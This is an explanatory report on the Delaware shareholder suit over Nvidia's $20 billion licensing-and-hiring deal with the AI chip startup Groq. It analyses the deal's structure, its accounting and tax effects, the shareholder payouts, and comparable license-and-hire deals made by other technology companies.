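# The lawsuit over Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal and the legal exposure of license-and-hire transactions

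## What Nvidia and Groq agreed, and what the lawsuit says

In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay about $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a smaller competitor, and to hire most of its staff. Nvidia did not buy Groq itself, which still sells computing over the internet. In October 2026 two former Groq engineers who had held shares in the company sued its directors in Delaware. They argue that the license and the hiring together amounted to a sale of Groq, and that the directors therefore owed shareholders a vote and a search for the best price. Groq rejects the claim. The result will matter to other startups because Google, Microsoft and Amazon have made similar deals.

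### Groq and its chips

Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016. Ross had earlier worked at Google and was one of the creators of its tensor processing unit, a custom AI chip that competes with Nvidia's, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia reaches licensing deal with Groq amid AI chip rivalry* notes. Sunny Madra was Groq's president. (The company has no connection with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.)

Groq designed its chip, the language processing unit (LPU), only for inference, which means running a trained AI model. Most of the industry uses Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for both training and inference. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the hardware has to read a large part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. A GPU keeps most of the weights in separate memory chips next to the processor, and fetching them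 can take longer than the arithmetic. Groq's design keeps them in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself.

But SRAM takes up a lot of room. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* reports that the LPU Nvidia now sells has 500 megabytes of it per chip. At that size, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would fill 140 chips. Nvidia puts 256 LPUs in a rack and pairs the rack with its own GPUs, using the LPUs to generate the model's output piece by piece.

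Investors valued Groq at $2.8 billion in August 2024 and at $6.9 billion in September 2025, when it raised another $750 million.

### The announcement of December 24, 2025

CNBC broke the news on December 24, reporting that Nvidia was buying Groq for $20 billion. Its main source was Alex Davis, the head of Disruptive, an investment firm that had backed Groq, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). Groq then issued a five-sentence statement that gave no price and did not mention a purchase. It said Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license to Groq's inference technology, meaning Groq could still use the technology and license it to others. Ross, Madra and "other members of the Groq team" would join Nvidia to develop the licensed technology. Groq would remain an independent company, with its chief financial officer, Simon Edwards, becoming chief executive, and its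 cloud service, GroqCloud, would continue without interruption.

Nvidia described the deal the same way. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told employees in an email that "we are not acquiring Groq as a company." Nvidia later stated in its annual report that it had bought no customer contracts, existing products or equity interests. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia had paid for "the right to use Groq's technology", which it planned to build into future products.

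Groq did not specify in its statement how many people "other members of the Groq team" covered. Axios, citing sources close to the deal, reported that around 90% of Groq's employees would join Nvidia. Babbage, who writes the newsletter The Chip Letter, took that to mean over 400 people. The two engineers who later sued allege that Nvidia hired "nearly all" of Groq's engineers, as many as 200. Both figures may be right, since Axios counted the whole staff and the plaintiffs counted only engineers. Axios was also reporting a plan, within days of the announcement, and some of those employees may never have moved. The count of engineers matters more for the lawsuit because the plaintiffs argue that hardly anyone able to develop the chip stayed behind.

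Groq continued as a different business. Groq, Inc. has since converted into a limited liability company, Groq LLC. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, Groq "pivoted entirely to AI cloud computing, dropping its chip design efforts." In August 2026 it announced that it would be among the first to install Nvidia's new LPU racks, so it now runs its cloud partly on Nvidia's version of Groq's own invention. This fits the plaintiffs' picture of a chip designer that gave up its chips. Because the license is "non-exclusive," Groq may still license its designs to someone else, but that right means less now that Groq has stopped developing them. Groq says it operates 13 data centers, and it has raised new money from investors, so critics who call it an empty shell go too far.

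### What a license-and-hire deal is

Lawyers and journalists usually call this kind of transaction a "reverse acqui-hire". Kazimirov, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, prefers "quasi-merger". A plainer name is "license-and-hire deal", because the buyer licenses a company's technology and hires the people who built it. The buyer does not purchase the company's shares, and the company continues to exist. Senator Warren's office (2026) defines the practice as acquiring control of a company's key assets "without acquiring the company itself", and counts Nvidia's September 2025 deal with the networking-chip startup Enfabrica as another case.

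The deal's form matters because each of the older ways of buying a business gives, or can give, shareholders a decision to make or a payment.

In a merger, two companies combine under a procedure set by corporate statute. The target's board approves the agreement, its shareholders normally vote on it, and their shares convert into cash or shares of the buyer. The combined company takes on all the target's property and debts, including any the buyer doesn't want.

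In a share purchase, the buyer deals with each shareholder individually, and each decides whether to sell. The company continues as before under a new owner.

An asset purchase is closer to what Nvidia did. The company sells property, such as patents, machines or contracts, and receives the payment itself. Its shareholders keep their shares in whatever is left, and the buyer can decline to take on most of its debts. Delaware requires a shareholder vote only if the sale covers all or substantially all of the company's assets.

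In an ordinary acqui-hire, a company buys a small startup chiefly for its employees and often shuts down the product soon afterwards. *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq talent grab* (2025), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, used "acquihire" more loosely to mean a license-and-hire deal, in which the buyer hires away the key staff and leaves a remnant of the company behind.

Groq's officers signed the license with the board's approval. The engineers took jobs at Nvidia under separate individual arrangements after Groq, according to the plaintiffs, released Nvidia to recruit them. Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on any of these steps taken alone, because a company can license its patents and employees can change jobs without shareholder approval. The central question in the lawsuit is whether the steps should count as one transaction.

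Some deals grouped with license-and-hire transactions don't fit the definition. Constellation Research compared Groq with Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. But Meta also became a part owner of Scale by investing at a valuation of $29 billion, while Nvidia took no shares in Groq through the December deal. Nvidia's agreement in about September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a clearer contrast. As in the Groq deal, Nvidia set a price and separate stock for the employees who would join it, but this time it is buying the whole company.

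### The company law behind the case

Delaware law governs the dealings among Groq's directors, officers and shareholders because the company was incorporated there, although its offices were in California. The state amended its corporate law in March 2025, partly to give directors clearer safe harbors for transactions in which some of them have a conflict of interest, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026. Groq signed its deal after the law changed, so the amended rules apply to the conflicts that the plaintiffs allege.

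Disputes of this sort go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which has no juries. A single judge, either the chancellor or a vice chancellor, finds the facts, applies the law and writes an opinion. The losing side can appeal to the state's Supreme Court. Because Chancery is a court of equity, its judges can choose from a wide range of remedies, and they have long examined whether people in positions of trust behaved fairly.

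A startup usually has two kinds of stock. Founders and employees hold common stock, which carries a vote and a portion of whatever is left after everyone with a prior claim has been paid. Venture investors hold preferred stock, which typically lets them recover their investment first if the company sells for little, and often gives them some control over the company. In a recent Delaware case about the biotechnology company Aurion, for example, one investor's preferred stock came with the right to name directors and veto major corporate actions, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

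The right to be paid first probably made little difference at Groq, because the deal was bringing in far more than the $3.3 billion or so that the company had raised, by Axios's count. Control may have mattered more, since the plaintiffs allege that investment funds with ties to Groq's board were among those that did better than ordinary holders.

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, regardless of who appointed them. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors decided properly, and most challenges to a board's decision fail as a result.

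An October 2026 ruling illustrates the presumption's reach. The directors of the biotechnology company Illumina had closed an acquisition despite a European Commission order forbidding it, and a shareholder sued them for knowingly breaking the law. Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti dismissed the case. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports that courts had since found that the Commission lacked jurisdiction, that the board had taken extensive legal advice, and that Fioravanti called the board's decision "an exercise in business judgment in the face of uncertain regulatory risk". The presumption weakens when the people who made the decision stood to gain from it personally, and the Groq plaintiffs build much of their case on that point.

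### Serebrin v. Ross

Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, former Groq engineers and shareholders, filed their complaint on Friday, October 2, 2026, and the court unsealed it the following Monday. The case, Serebrin v. Ross, C.A. No. 2026-1291-LWW, is before Vice Chancellor Lori W. Will. They are suing both on behalf of other shareholders in the same position (a proposed class action) and on behalf of the company (a derivative action).

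The fullest published account, by the law firm Mogin Law in the National Law Review, lists the defendants as Groq's directors, its officers and the successor company. Rutz (2026), in *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, mentions the directors and one former officer. The case is named after Ross, who was both a director and the chief executive.

Nvidia is not a defendant, although some press reports said it was. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), for instance, wrote in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* that the engineers had sued "Nvidia and others". Nvidia had no fiduciary duty to Groq's shareholders, which is probably much of the reason it wasn't sued. The plaintiffs also did not sue the four investment funds they describe as conflicted: BlackRock, Social Capital, Infinitum and Disruptive.

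Serebrin and Rubin allege that Groq's board used a license and a round of hiring to give Nvidia what a buyer of the company would have wanted, its core technology and nearly all the engineers who could develop it. They argue that this was in substance a sale, so the directors should have looked for the best price and held a shareholder vote beforehand, and that the directors did neither. They also say Ross and Madra negotiated with Nvidia while discussing their own future jobs and pay there. Insiders and funds tied to the board allegedly received benefits that other shareholders did not, including part of a $3 billion pool of Nvidia stock for departing staff, separate from the $17 billion license fee. Groq later cashed out the outside shareholders at a price the plaintiffs call unfair. No court has tested these allegations.

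Groq told CNBC that the suit is "meritless" and that the license "delivered exceptional value for Groq, our investors, and our employees." It added that it would defend itself vigorously, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces după acordul de 20 de miliarde*, a Romanian report of the Financial Times story. The terms give Groq's claim about value some support. The $17 billion fee is well over twice what investors had thought the whole company was worth three months earlier, and Axios reported at the time that most shareholders would receive payouts tied to the $20 billion figure. But a good price does not settle whether shareholders should have had a vote or whether an open search would have found a better price.

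The plaintiffs concede that "no Delaware decision has directly answered the question this case raises." They need Vice Chancellor Will to extend judge-made rules for mergers and asset sales to a transaction that is formally neither. The deal's structure is also at issue in antitrust law, where the Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether the companies chose it to avoid merger review.

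As of early December 2026, the press had reported no formal answer from the defendants, no motion to dismiss and no ruling. Coverage since October has been mostly commentary, such as Dubin's *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math* (2026). Defendants in Chancery usually begin with a motion to dismiss. If Groq's directors file one, the judge will assume at that stage that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would be a breach of the law.

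## Where the $20 billion went

Of Nvidia's $20 billion, $17 billion was a license fee paid to Groq and $3 billion was stock that went directly to departing employees. Groq had to pay tax on the fee before passing the rest to shareholders.

### The license fee

Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when the deal closed on December 24, 2025, and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which took the figures from Nvidia's annual report. The $4.0 billion includes imputed interest, the small part of a deferred payment that accountants treat as interest on a loan from the seller. That probably explains why Nvidia recorded a purchase of $16.9 billion instead of $17 billion.

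Nvidia had probably not paid the second installment by April 26, 2026. Its quarterly report for the period ending that day, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists only $87 million of spending on acquisitions. Nvidia could have afforded the payment, since its operations brought in about $50 billion of cash that quarter, roughly three times the whole license fee.

### How Nvidia recorded the purchase

When a company buys a business, US accounting rules require it to list what it bought, put a fair value on each item, and record the rest of the price as goodwill. If a buyer pays $100 million for a bakery chain whose ovens, leases and brand are worth $60 million, the other $40 million is goodwill. It covers things the buyer paid for but can't list separately, such as a trained staff and the prospect of growth.

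Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion and recorded the other $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, as goodwill. In its annual report, which Tom's Hardware quotes, Nvidia described this goodwill as "primarily attributable to the workforce and future development of the licensed technology." Groq accounted for more than two-thirds of the $20.8 billion in goodwill that Nvidia held from all its acquisitions at the end of January 2026.

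These entries help the plaintiffs. Under the accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business, so neither a patent license nor a round of hiring creates any on its own. Nvidia must therefore have treated the license and the hiring as a single purchase and concluded that together they made up a business. The plaintiffs want the court to look at the deal in much the same way.

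But "business" has a broad meaning in accounting. A team of engineers and the technology they work on can qualify if together they can produce something, even if the buyer takes no customers, products or shares. So Huang could accurately tell employees that Nvidia was not acquiring Groq as a company while Nvidia's accountants recorded the purchase of a business. Nvidia's books also don't show what Groq kept, which a Delaware court would need to know before deciding whether Groq had sold substantially all of its assets.

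The $14.4 billion is goodwill, which includes the value of Groq's engineers because accounting rules do not let the buyer of a business record its workforce as a separate asset. Goodwill also includes everything else that is hard to list, such as any extra Nvidia paid to close quickly or to keep Groq's chips away from a competitor. Tom's Hardware concludes from the figures that Nvidia valued the design team and the technology's future development far more than the design itself. Nvidia's own explanation supports that reading, but nobody arrived at the $14.4 billion by valuing the team.

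The defendants can also use the $14.4 billion goodwill figure. It is part of the license fee, which Nvidia paid to Groq, not to the engineers. If most of it was for the workforce, Groq's shareholders have already been sharing in the payment for the team.

The $3 billion of stock is not part of the $16.9 billion. It consists of restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that employees receive over time if they stay in the job. Nvidia records RSUs as an employee cost and spreads it over the years in which employees earn them, on average about 2.6 years for the awards outstanding in April. Nvidia's accounts therefore treat the fee as the price of a business and the RSUs as pay. The plaintiffs argue that some of the RSUs were really part of the price.

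### The tax on the fee

A corporation and its shareholders pay tax separately. The license fee was income for Groq, so Groq owed federal corporate tax on it at 21%. Shareholders then owed tax on any gain when Groq distributed the rest to them. If Nvidia had bought their shares instead, the money would have gone directly to them, and Groq would have had no taxable income from the deal.

The plaintiffs allege that the board's choice of structure cost shareholders roughly $3.5 billion in this way, according to Mogin Law's National Law Review summary of the complaint. That is about 21% of $17 billion, or $3.57 billion. The table below follows $17 billion along both routes. It assumes that shareholders pay the top federal rate on long-term gains, 20%, on what they receive, and ignores what they originally paid for their shares.

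| Billions of dollars | License fee | Share purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Groq's corporate tax (21%) | 3.6 | 0 |
| Reaches shareholders | 13.4 | 17.0 |
| Shareholders' own tax (20%) | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Shareholders keep | 10.7 | 13.6 |

On these assumptions, shareholders who pay tax end up about $2.9 billion worse off with the license. Their loss is smaller than Groq's $3.6 billion tax bill because they would also have owed tax on the extra money. A pension fund or university endowment that pays no tax on its gains would lose its full share of the $3.6 billion.

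Groq's actual tax bill could be different. Startups usually lose money for years, and a company can deduct some of its past losses from later income. Every $1 billion of losses that Groq could use would have cut its federal tax by $210 million. State taxes could have raised the bill. The plaintiffs' figure is close to the simple calculation, so they don't appear to be assuming large deductions.

A bigger problem is the assumption that Nvidia would have paid $17 billion either way. A company that buys technology and goodwill can usually deduct the cost from its taxable income in equal parts over 15 years, but it normally gets no such deduction for buying another corporation's shares. If Nvidia can deduct the whole $17 billion, it saves about $240 million in tax a year, or $3.6 billion in total, which is as much tax as Groq paid.

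Those savings arrive slowly, however, while Groq's tax was due within months. Nvidia's savings are worth about $2 billion today if discounted at 8% a year, or about $2.5 billion at 5%. Using the 8% rate, the license cost Nvidia about $15 billion after tax, so it should have been willing to pay about the same for the shares, other things being equal. Shareholders would then have received about $15 billion instead of $13.4 billion. The difference, around $1.5 billion before their own taxes, is less than half of what the plaintiffs say the structure cost. To recover the full $3.5 billion, Groq's board would have had to persuade Nvidia to give up its deductions without asking for a lower price.

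A buyer of Groq's shares would also have acquired its data centers, cloud service and debts. Under the license, shareholders kept their interest in all of these, at least for a while. A purchase of the whole company would also have faced a merger review that the license did not go through, so Nvidia might not have offered to buy Groq on any terms the board would have accepted.

The tax rules also made the RSUs a cheap way for Nvidia to pay people. After corporate tax, Groq had about 79 cents to distribute from each dollar of the license fee. Groq owed no corporate tax on the RSUs because they didn't pass through the company, and Nvidia can normally deduct the value of the shares when employees receive them. The employees pay tax on the shares as wages, generally at a higher rate than investors pay on long-term gains. Both sides therefore had an ordinary tax reason to pay the departing staff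 in stock, even though every dollar they moved from the fee to the RSUs reduced what the other shareholders received.

### What employees and investors received

Axios published the most detailed account of the payouts a few days after the announcement, relying on sources close to the deal. About 85% of the per-share payments "tied to the $20 billion valuation" would come up front, another 10% in mid-2026 and the remainder at the end of that year.

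Employees' payments depended on how much of their stock had vested, meaning how much they had earned. Startups usually grant employees shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that vest gradually over several years. Employees who leave normally lose whatever hasn't vested. For a new employee, nothing typically vests until the end of the first year, which is called the cliff.

| Group | Vested equity | Unvested equity |
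|---|---|---|
| About 50 employees moving to Nvidia | Cash | Cash, with all vesting accelerated |
| Other employees moving to Nvidia | Cash | Nvidia stock that vests on a schedule |
| Employees staying at Groq | Cash | A package including a stake in the continuing business, by Axios's account; the plaintiffs allege that ordinary employees lost unvested options |

Groq also waived the one-year vesting cliff for employees with less than a year at the company, whether they were leaving or staying, so that they would get some money immediately. Groq had never before organized a sale in which employees or investors could cash out their shares. The deal gave some early engineers their first money from stock they had held for years.

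The plaintiffs allege that insiders had their unvested equity accelerated while rank-and-file employees had unvested options cancelled. This account partly overlaps with Axios's. The insiders may well be among the 50 or so employees Axios mentioned but did not name. The cancelled options may have belonged to people who stayed at Groq. Axios reported that they would get cash for their vested shares and a "package" on top, but did not explain what would happen to their unvested ones. A stake in the continuing business could have been worth more or less than the options it replaced. Axios was also reporting the companies' plans in December 2025, while the plaintiffs are describing what they say had happened by the following October.

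The purpose of the $3 billion in RSUs is less clear. Axios's sources said that Nvidia would replace the departing employees' unvested Groq shares with its own stock, valuing Groq at $20 billion. If that accounts for most of the RSUs, the headline price would be $17 billion for shares that people already owned and $3 billion for shares that departing employees were still earning. Antena 3, following the Financial Times, instead describes the $3 billion as a bonus pool for certain engineers, including Ross. The plaintiffs allege that Ross and other senior employees were allowed to "take a discount" on their Groq shares and receive separate payment for following the technology to Nvidia. The individual employment agreements should specify whether each grant replaced Groq equity or came in addition to it, which would settle much of this.

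The tax bill is hard to reconcile with Axios's account. If investors' shares and vested employee shares made up $17 billion of the $20 billion valuation, Groq would have had $13.4 billion of the fee left for those holders after paying about $3.6 billion in tax, or 79% of the full price. It had some other cash, including whatever remained of the $750 million it had raised in September, but probably not enough to fill the gap. Either Groq's tax bill was much smaller than the plaintiffs say, or payouts "tied to" the $20 billion valuation were somewhat less than a full share of it. In the second case, employees who received Nvidia stock for their unvested shares could have got a better price per share than investors who were paid in cash, though they would have had to stay at Nvidia to collect it.

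### Selling, splitting and refinancing the rest

Groq still had its data centers, its cloud customers, the rights to its own designs and the employees who had not moved to Nvidia. The board approached 36 potential buyers for this business, but none made a compelling offer, according to Mogin Law's account of the complaint.

Both sides can use that result. The defendants can argue that the business was not worth much because 36 parties turned it down, and that a low price for the remaining shares was therefore reasonable. The plaintiffs object that Nvidia already had its license and most of the engineers by then, so the search showed what bidders would pay for what was left, not what they would have paid for Groq in early December. Chip companies had little reason to buy Groq when it had hardly any chip designers left. A data-center operator might have been more interested, but the cloud business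 was small and losing money. According to investor documents cited by the research firm Sacra, it had more than $40 million in revenue and more than $64 million in expenses in 2025.

With no buyer, Groq's board took three steps in the first half of 2026. It first distributed the license money to shareholders, after which a Groq share was mainly a claim on the cloud business. It then converted the company from a corporation, Groq, Inc., into a limited liability company, Groq LLC. An LLC can usually choose to have its profits taxed only once, as its owners' income, though Groq may have had other reasons for converting. Finally, it paid the minority holders for what remained of their stakes and ended their ownership. The plaintiffs allege that Groq calculated the buyout price by a method that gave little or no value to the technology it had kept, or to the business as a going concern.

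On May 28, Reuters reported in *Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports* (Rooprai, 2026) that investors had already received payouts and expected a final cash distribution soon, ahead of the end-of-year date in the original plan. Existing shareholders would then be able to invest in a new company, which Groq's backers were calling "Groq 2.0". A source confirmed the plan to Reuters later that day.

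Two existing investors, Disruptive and Infinitum, agreed to backstop the fundraising by buying whatever the other investors did not. On June 22 Groq (2026) announced that it had raised the $650 million. Disruptive and Infinitum led the round, and investors who had "elected to reinvest" joined them.

The chance to reinvest matters to the claim that Groq forced out its outside shareholders cheaply. A shareholder who thought the buyout price was too low could, in principle, have put the cash back in and kept a stake in the business. How much that helps the defendants depends on who received the offer and on what terms. Rooprai refers to existing shareholders generally and does not say whether former employees with small holdings could reinvest on the same terms as the funds. The plaintiffs allege that funds tied to the board also got financing rights, continued control, seats in the new LLC,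 and warrants, which are rights to buy more of the company later at a set price.

A backstop helps a company when its fundraising might fail, because the investor providing it may have to put in more money than it wanted to. But when the share price is low, the backstop also favors that investor, who gets first claim on any shares the other shareholders don't buy. Alex Davis, who runs Disruptive, was also chairman of Groq's board, and John Yetimoglu, who runs Infinitum, was a director.

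On August 17, eight weeks after the June announcement, Groq (2026) announced another $350 million. Disruptive again led the round, which valued the company at $3.5 billion. Mogin Law and Antena 3 describe Nvidia as having taken part, but Groq referred only to "planned participation from NVIDIA" and said the fundraising still had to meet the usual closing conditions.

Groq, which raised this money, rents out computing power. It expects to expand from 54 megawatts of data-center capacity to more than 200 in 2027, and it now offers clusters of Nvidia hardware for both training and running models. Groq named Simon Edwards chief executive in December, but by June Adam Winter held the job, and by August Davis had become executive chairman. The company still employs engineers who know how to run large numbers of LPUs, and it advertises that experience as its main advantage over other cloud providers.

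Some of the new money will probably go to Nvidia. Groq said in June that the $650 million would help it equip its data centers with Nvidia's LPU racks, called LPX. If Nvidia invested in the August round, it was helping to finance a customer.

### The buyout price and the $3.5 billion valuation

Mogin Law calls the August valuation the plaintiffs' strongest evidence on price. Groq cashed out its minority holders on the basis that the remaining business had little value, and about eight weeks later investors valued the company at $3.5 billion. Mogin Law does not give the buyout price, so the gap can't be calculated, but the right figure to compare the price with is lower than $3.5 billion.

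Startup valuations usually come in two forms. A pre-money valuation is what investors think a company is worth before they put their money in, and a post-money valuation adds the new money. Mogin Law describes the $3.5 billion as post-money. It therefore includes the $350 million that investors were putting in at the time, and without that money the company was worth $3.15 billion. Groq had also raised $650 million in June. If it still had that money, or had spent it on equipment worth what it cost, then the business that the former shareholders had owned was worth about $2.5 billion:

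$3.5 billion − $0.35 billion − $0.65 billion = $2.5 billion

The former shareholders contributed none of that $1 billion, unless they reinvested, and have no claim to it. A fair comparison would set the total value Groq used for the buyout against about $2.5 billion. Comparing it with $3.5 billion would exaggerate the difference by the $1 billion of new money.

Even $2.5 billion may be too high. Investors calculate a startup's valuation by multiplying the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares, but the older shares are often worth less because the newest ones usually carry extra rights, such as being paid first if the company fails. The $2.5 billion is also around 60 times the cloud service's 2025 revenue. Groq had other income from selling chip systems and running data centers for customers, but a price that high depends mostly on expansion that the June fundraising was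 supposed to pay for. Without that money, the business might have been worth far less.

Disruptive led the August round, and its chief executive was also Groq's executive chairman, so the price is weaker evidence of what an outsider would have paid. But this doesn't help the defendants much. If the valuation was too high, Disruptive was overpaying with its own investors' money. If it was about right, people who sat on Groq's board had bought out the smaller shareholders shortly before putting a much higher value on the same business. If Nvidia did invest, its investment would be more independent evidence of the valuation, although Nvidia had its own reasons for wanting a customer to grow.

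The defendants could still argue that Groq became more valuable over the summer. It hired new technology and product chiefs in July, joined Nvidia's cloud partner program in August and was among the first to order the LPX racks, which had gone into production. A court would normally judge the buyout by what the board knew or could have known at the time, so later good news that nobody expected would not count against the defendants. But Groq was already planning most of this in June, when its announcement covered the new executives, the LPX racks and the expansion toward 200 megawatts. The board would find it hard to argue that these plans were worth billions in August but almost nothing eight weeks earlier.

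### How a small shareholder did

Axios ended its December report with "Everyone gets paid. A lot." The plaintiffs say that shareholders lost billions. The example of an engineer who owned one ten-thousandth of Groq, fully vested, shows how both could be true.

When investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, that stake was worth $690,000 on paper, and the engineer had no easy way to sell it. If Groq paid 21% tax on the license fee and distributed the rest, the engineer received about $1.34 million in cash before personal taxes over the following months, nearly double the stake's September value.

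If Nvidia had paid the same $17 billion for Groq's shares, the engineer would have received up to $360,000 more, or about $150,000 more if Nvidia had lowered its price to offset the lost deductions. With the remaining business valued at $2.5 billion, the engineer's ten-thousandth of it would have been worth another $250,000, less whatever Groq paid in the buyout. On the figures most favorable to the plaintiffs, the engineer made a large profit but was still underpaid by about $600,000.

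## Why AI companies use license-and-hire deals

Microsoft made the first prominent license-and-hire deal in AI in March 2024, with the chatbot startup Inflection, and Amazon, Google and Meta had followed by the summer of 2025, before Nvidia's deal with Groq. Groq's shareholders would probably have kept more of the money if Nvidia had bought their shares, but a license-and-hire deal lets the buyer close quickly, hire the people it wants and leave the rest of the company behind. It also lets the buyer avoid an automatic merger review, which some scholars consider the real motive.

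### How the earlier deals turned out

*Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) traces what happened to the people and companies in five of these deals. The law review article *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) and *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman) give more of the deals' terms. CNBC reported the price of the Enfabrica deal.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What investors and remaining staff received | What became of the company |
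|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | The founders and nearly all of about 70 employees | Investors reportedly got 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | New managers; now mainly licenses its technology to other companies |
| Amazon–Adept (AI agents), June 2024 | Disputed: $25 million, or about $330 million in total | The founders and about two-thirds of employees | Investors roughly broke even | Four employees left by August 2025 |
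| Google–Character.AI (chatbots), August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The founders and about 30 of 130 employees | Investors sold their shares; remaining staff got cash and new equity | Stopped building its own models; bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Meta–Scale AI (training data), June 2025 | About $14 billion, for a 49% stake | The chief executive and a few top researchers | Shareholders got a $12.8 billion dividend | Still operating; cut 200 jobs in July 2025 |
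| Google–Windsurf (coding tools), July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The founders and core technical team | Investors got part of the fee; about 250 staff were left without leaders | Cognition, another AI startup, bought it within days |
| Nvidia–Enfabrica (networking chips), September 2025 | More than $900 million in cash and stock | The chief executive and other employees | No published figures | No published account |

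Inflection's investors reportedly received 1.1 times their money. They had put in more than $1.5 billion, so a return at that rate would total at least $1.65 billion, about $1 billion more than Microsoft's $650 million. Either Inflection still had enough money to cover the difference, or only some of the investors got that return.

Accounts of the Adept deal also conflict. Haekens gives a license fee of $25 million but cites a New York Times report that Amazon would pay at least $330 million in total. Adept had raised $414 million, so even the larger sum would not have repaid investors in full unless the company had cash left over.

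Character.AI's investors did much better, since Google paid $2.7 billion to a company they had valued at $1 billion. The employees who stayed became its owners, but they could not afford to train new models. The company later faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and it announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Shareholders in a bankrupt company normally get nothing until it has repaid its creditors, so the equity that employees received in 2024 may now be worthless, though they also received some cash.

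Windsurf's remaining staff were luckier. After OpenAI's attempt to buy the company for about $3 billion fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders on a Friday. By the following Monday, Cognition had agreed to buy the rest of the company.

### What buyers gain

The parties to a large US acquisition normally have to notify the antitrust agencies and wait up to 30 days before closing, and a full investigation can add months. Companies that make license-and-hire deals have treated these deals as exempt from this rule. Nvidia announced and closed its deal with Groq on the same day.

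The startup's shareholders also benefit from a quick closing, because a long review may end with no sale. Adobe's $20 billion agreement to buy Figma, a design-software company, collapsed in 2023 under pressure from antitrust agencies. Figma's investors could not have been sure then that they would end up richer without the sale. The company went public in July 2025 and was worth $67.7 billion by the end of its first day of trading.

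A license-and-hire deal also lets the buyer make offers only to the employees it wants, whereas in a merger it takes on everyone and has to lay off the rest. Amazon used the structure again in August 2024 with Covariant, a robotics startup, paying $380 million and hiring the founders and about a quarter of the employees.

A license-and-hire deal lets the buyer direct more of its money to the people it most wants to keep. Suppose a company buys all the shares of a startup for $1 billion. An investor with 20% receives $200 million, and a talented engineer who joined recently and owns 0.01% receives $100,000. If the buyer instead pays the startup $800 million and sets aside $200 million of its own stock for the staff it hires, the engineer might get several million dollars if they stay for a few years. The investor's share falls to $160 million, even before tax. The buyer and the engineers it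 hires therefore benefit, possibly at other shareholders' expense.

Buyers often add retention pay to ordinary acquisitions too. A license-and-hire deal makes this easier because the buyer negotiates pay with the people it wants to hire and has no obligations to the startup's other employees.

It is less clear how well these deals retain workers. Joshua Wright, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), writes in Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* that workers who arrive through such deals leave at much higher rates than other employees. Fridman cites research by Seitz and Lehmann that found people stay longer when a company hires their whole team. Both findings could be right, because Wright compares these workers with ordinary recruits.

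Finally, a license-and-hire deal lets the buyer leave behind businesses and debts it doesn't want. In a merger, the target's debts pass to the buyer, and they can include the cost of lawsuits, even some that nobody has filed yet. Nvidia did not take on Groq's cloud service, nor did Google take on Character.AI's chatbot business or its debts. That gave Google only partial protection, because families who sued Character.AI over their children's deaths also sued Google.

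### Why buyers pay the startup at all

A license-and-hire deal gives the buyer rights to a startup's technology and can protect it from a lawsuit over the hiring. A buyer that mainly wants the engineers could offer them jobs without a deal, because California, where many of these startups are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to work for a competitor. But engineers who leave cannot take patents or trade secrets with them, and their old employer may sue. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the license and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

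The fees still look high for licenses that other companies can also obtain. Fridman compares them with AI licensing deals since 2020, which ranged from $500,000 to $50 million a year, and with the $240 million that was the largest up-front fee for a drug license as of 2018. The comparison is rough because the AI deals were for data, not software. But most of the gaps are large enough to suggest that the buyers were paying for something besides the technology.

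Much of the rest probably goes to keeping investors content. Founders who leave may later want to start another company, and they would need venture investors to trust them. Haekens draws on older research by Polsky and Coyle, who found the same concern behind ordinary acqui-hires. Big technology companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the venture firms that fund the startups they may want next. Greylock, for example, had backed both Inflection and Adept.

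### What the structure costs

The startup's shareholders usually bear the extra tax, as they did at Groq, although a buyer that can deduct the fee may be willing to pay more.

Because the license is non-exclusive, the buyer also can't stop competitors from licensing the same technology. Microsoft's license left Inflection free to license its models to others, which is now most of Inflection's business. Groq's right to do the same poses little risk to Nvidia now that most of Groq's engineers have left, but a non-exclusive license would be much less attractive to a buyer that mainly wanted the technology.

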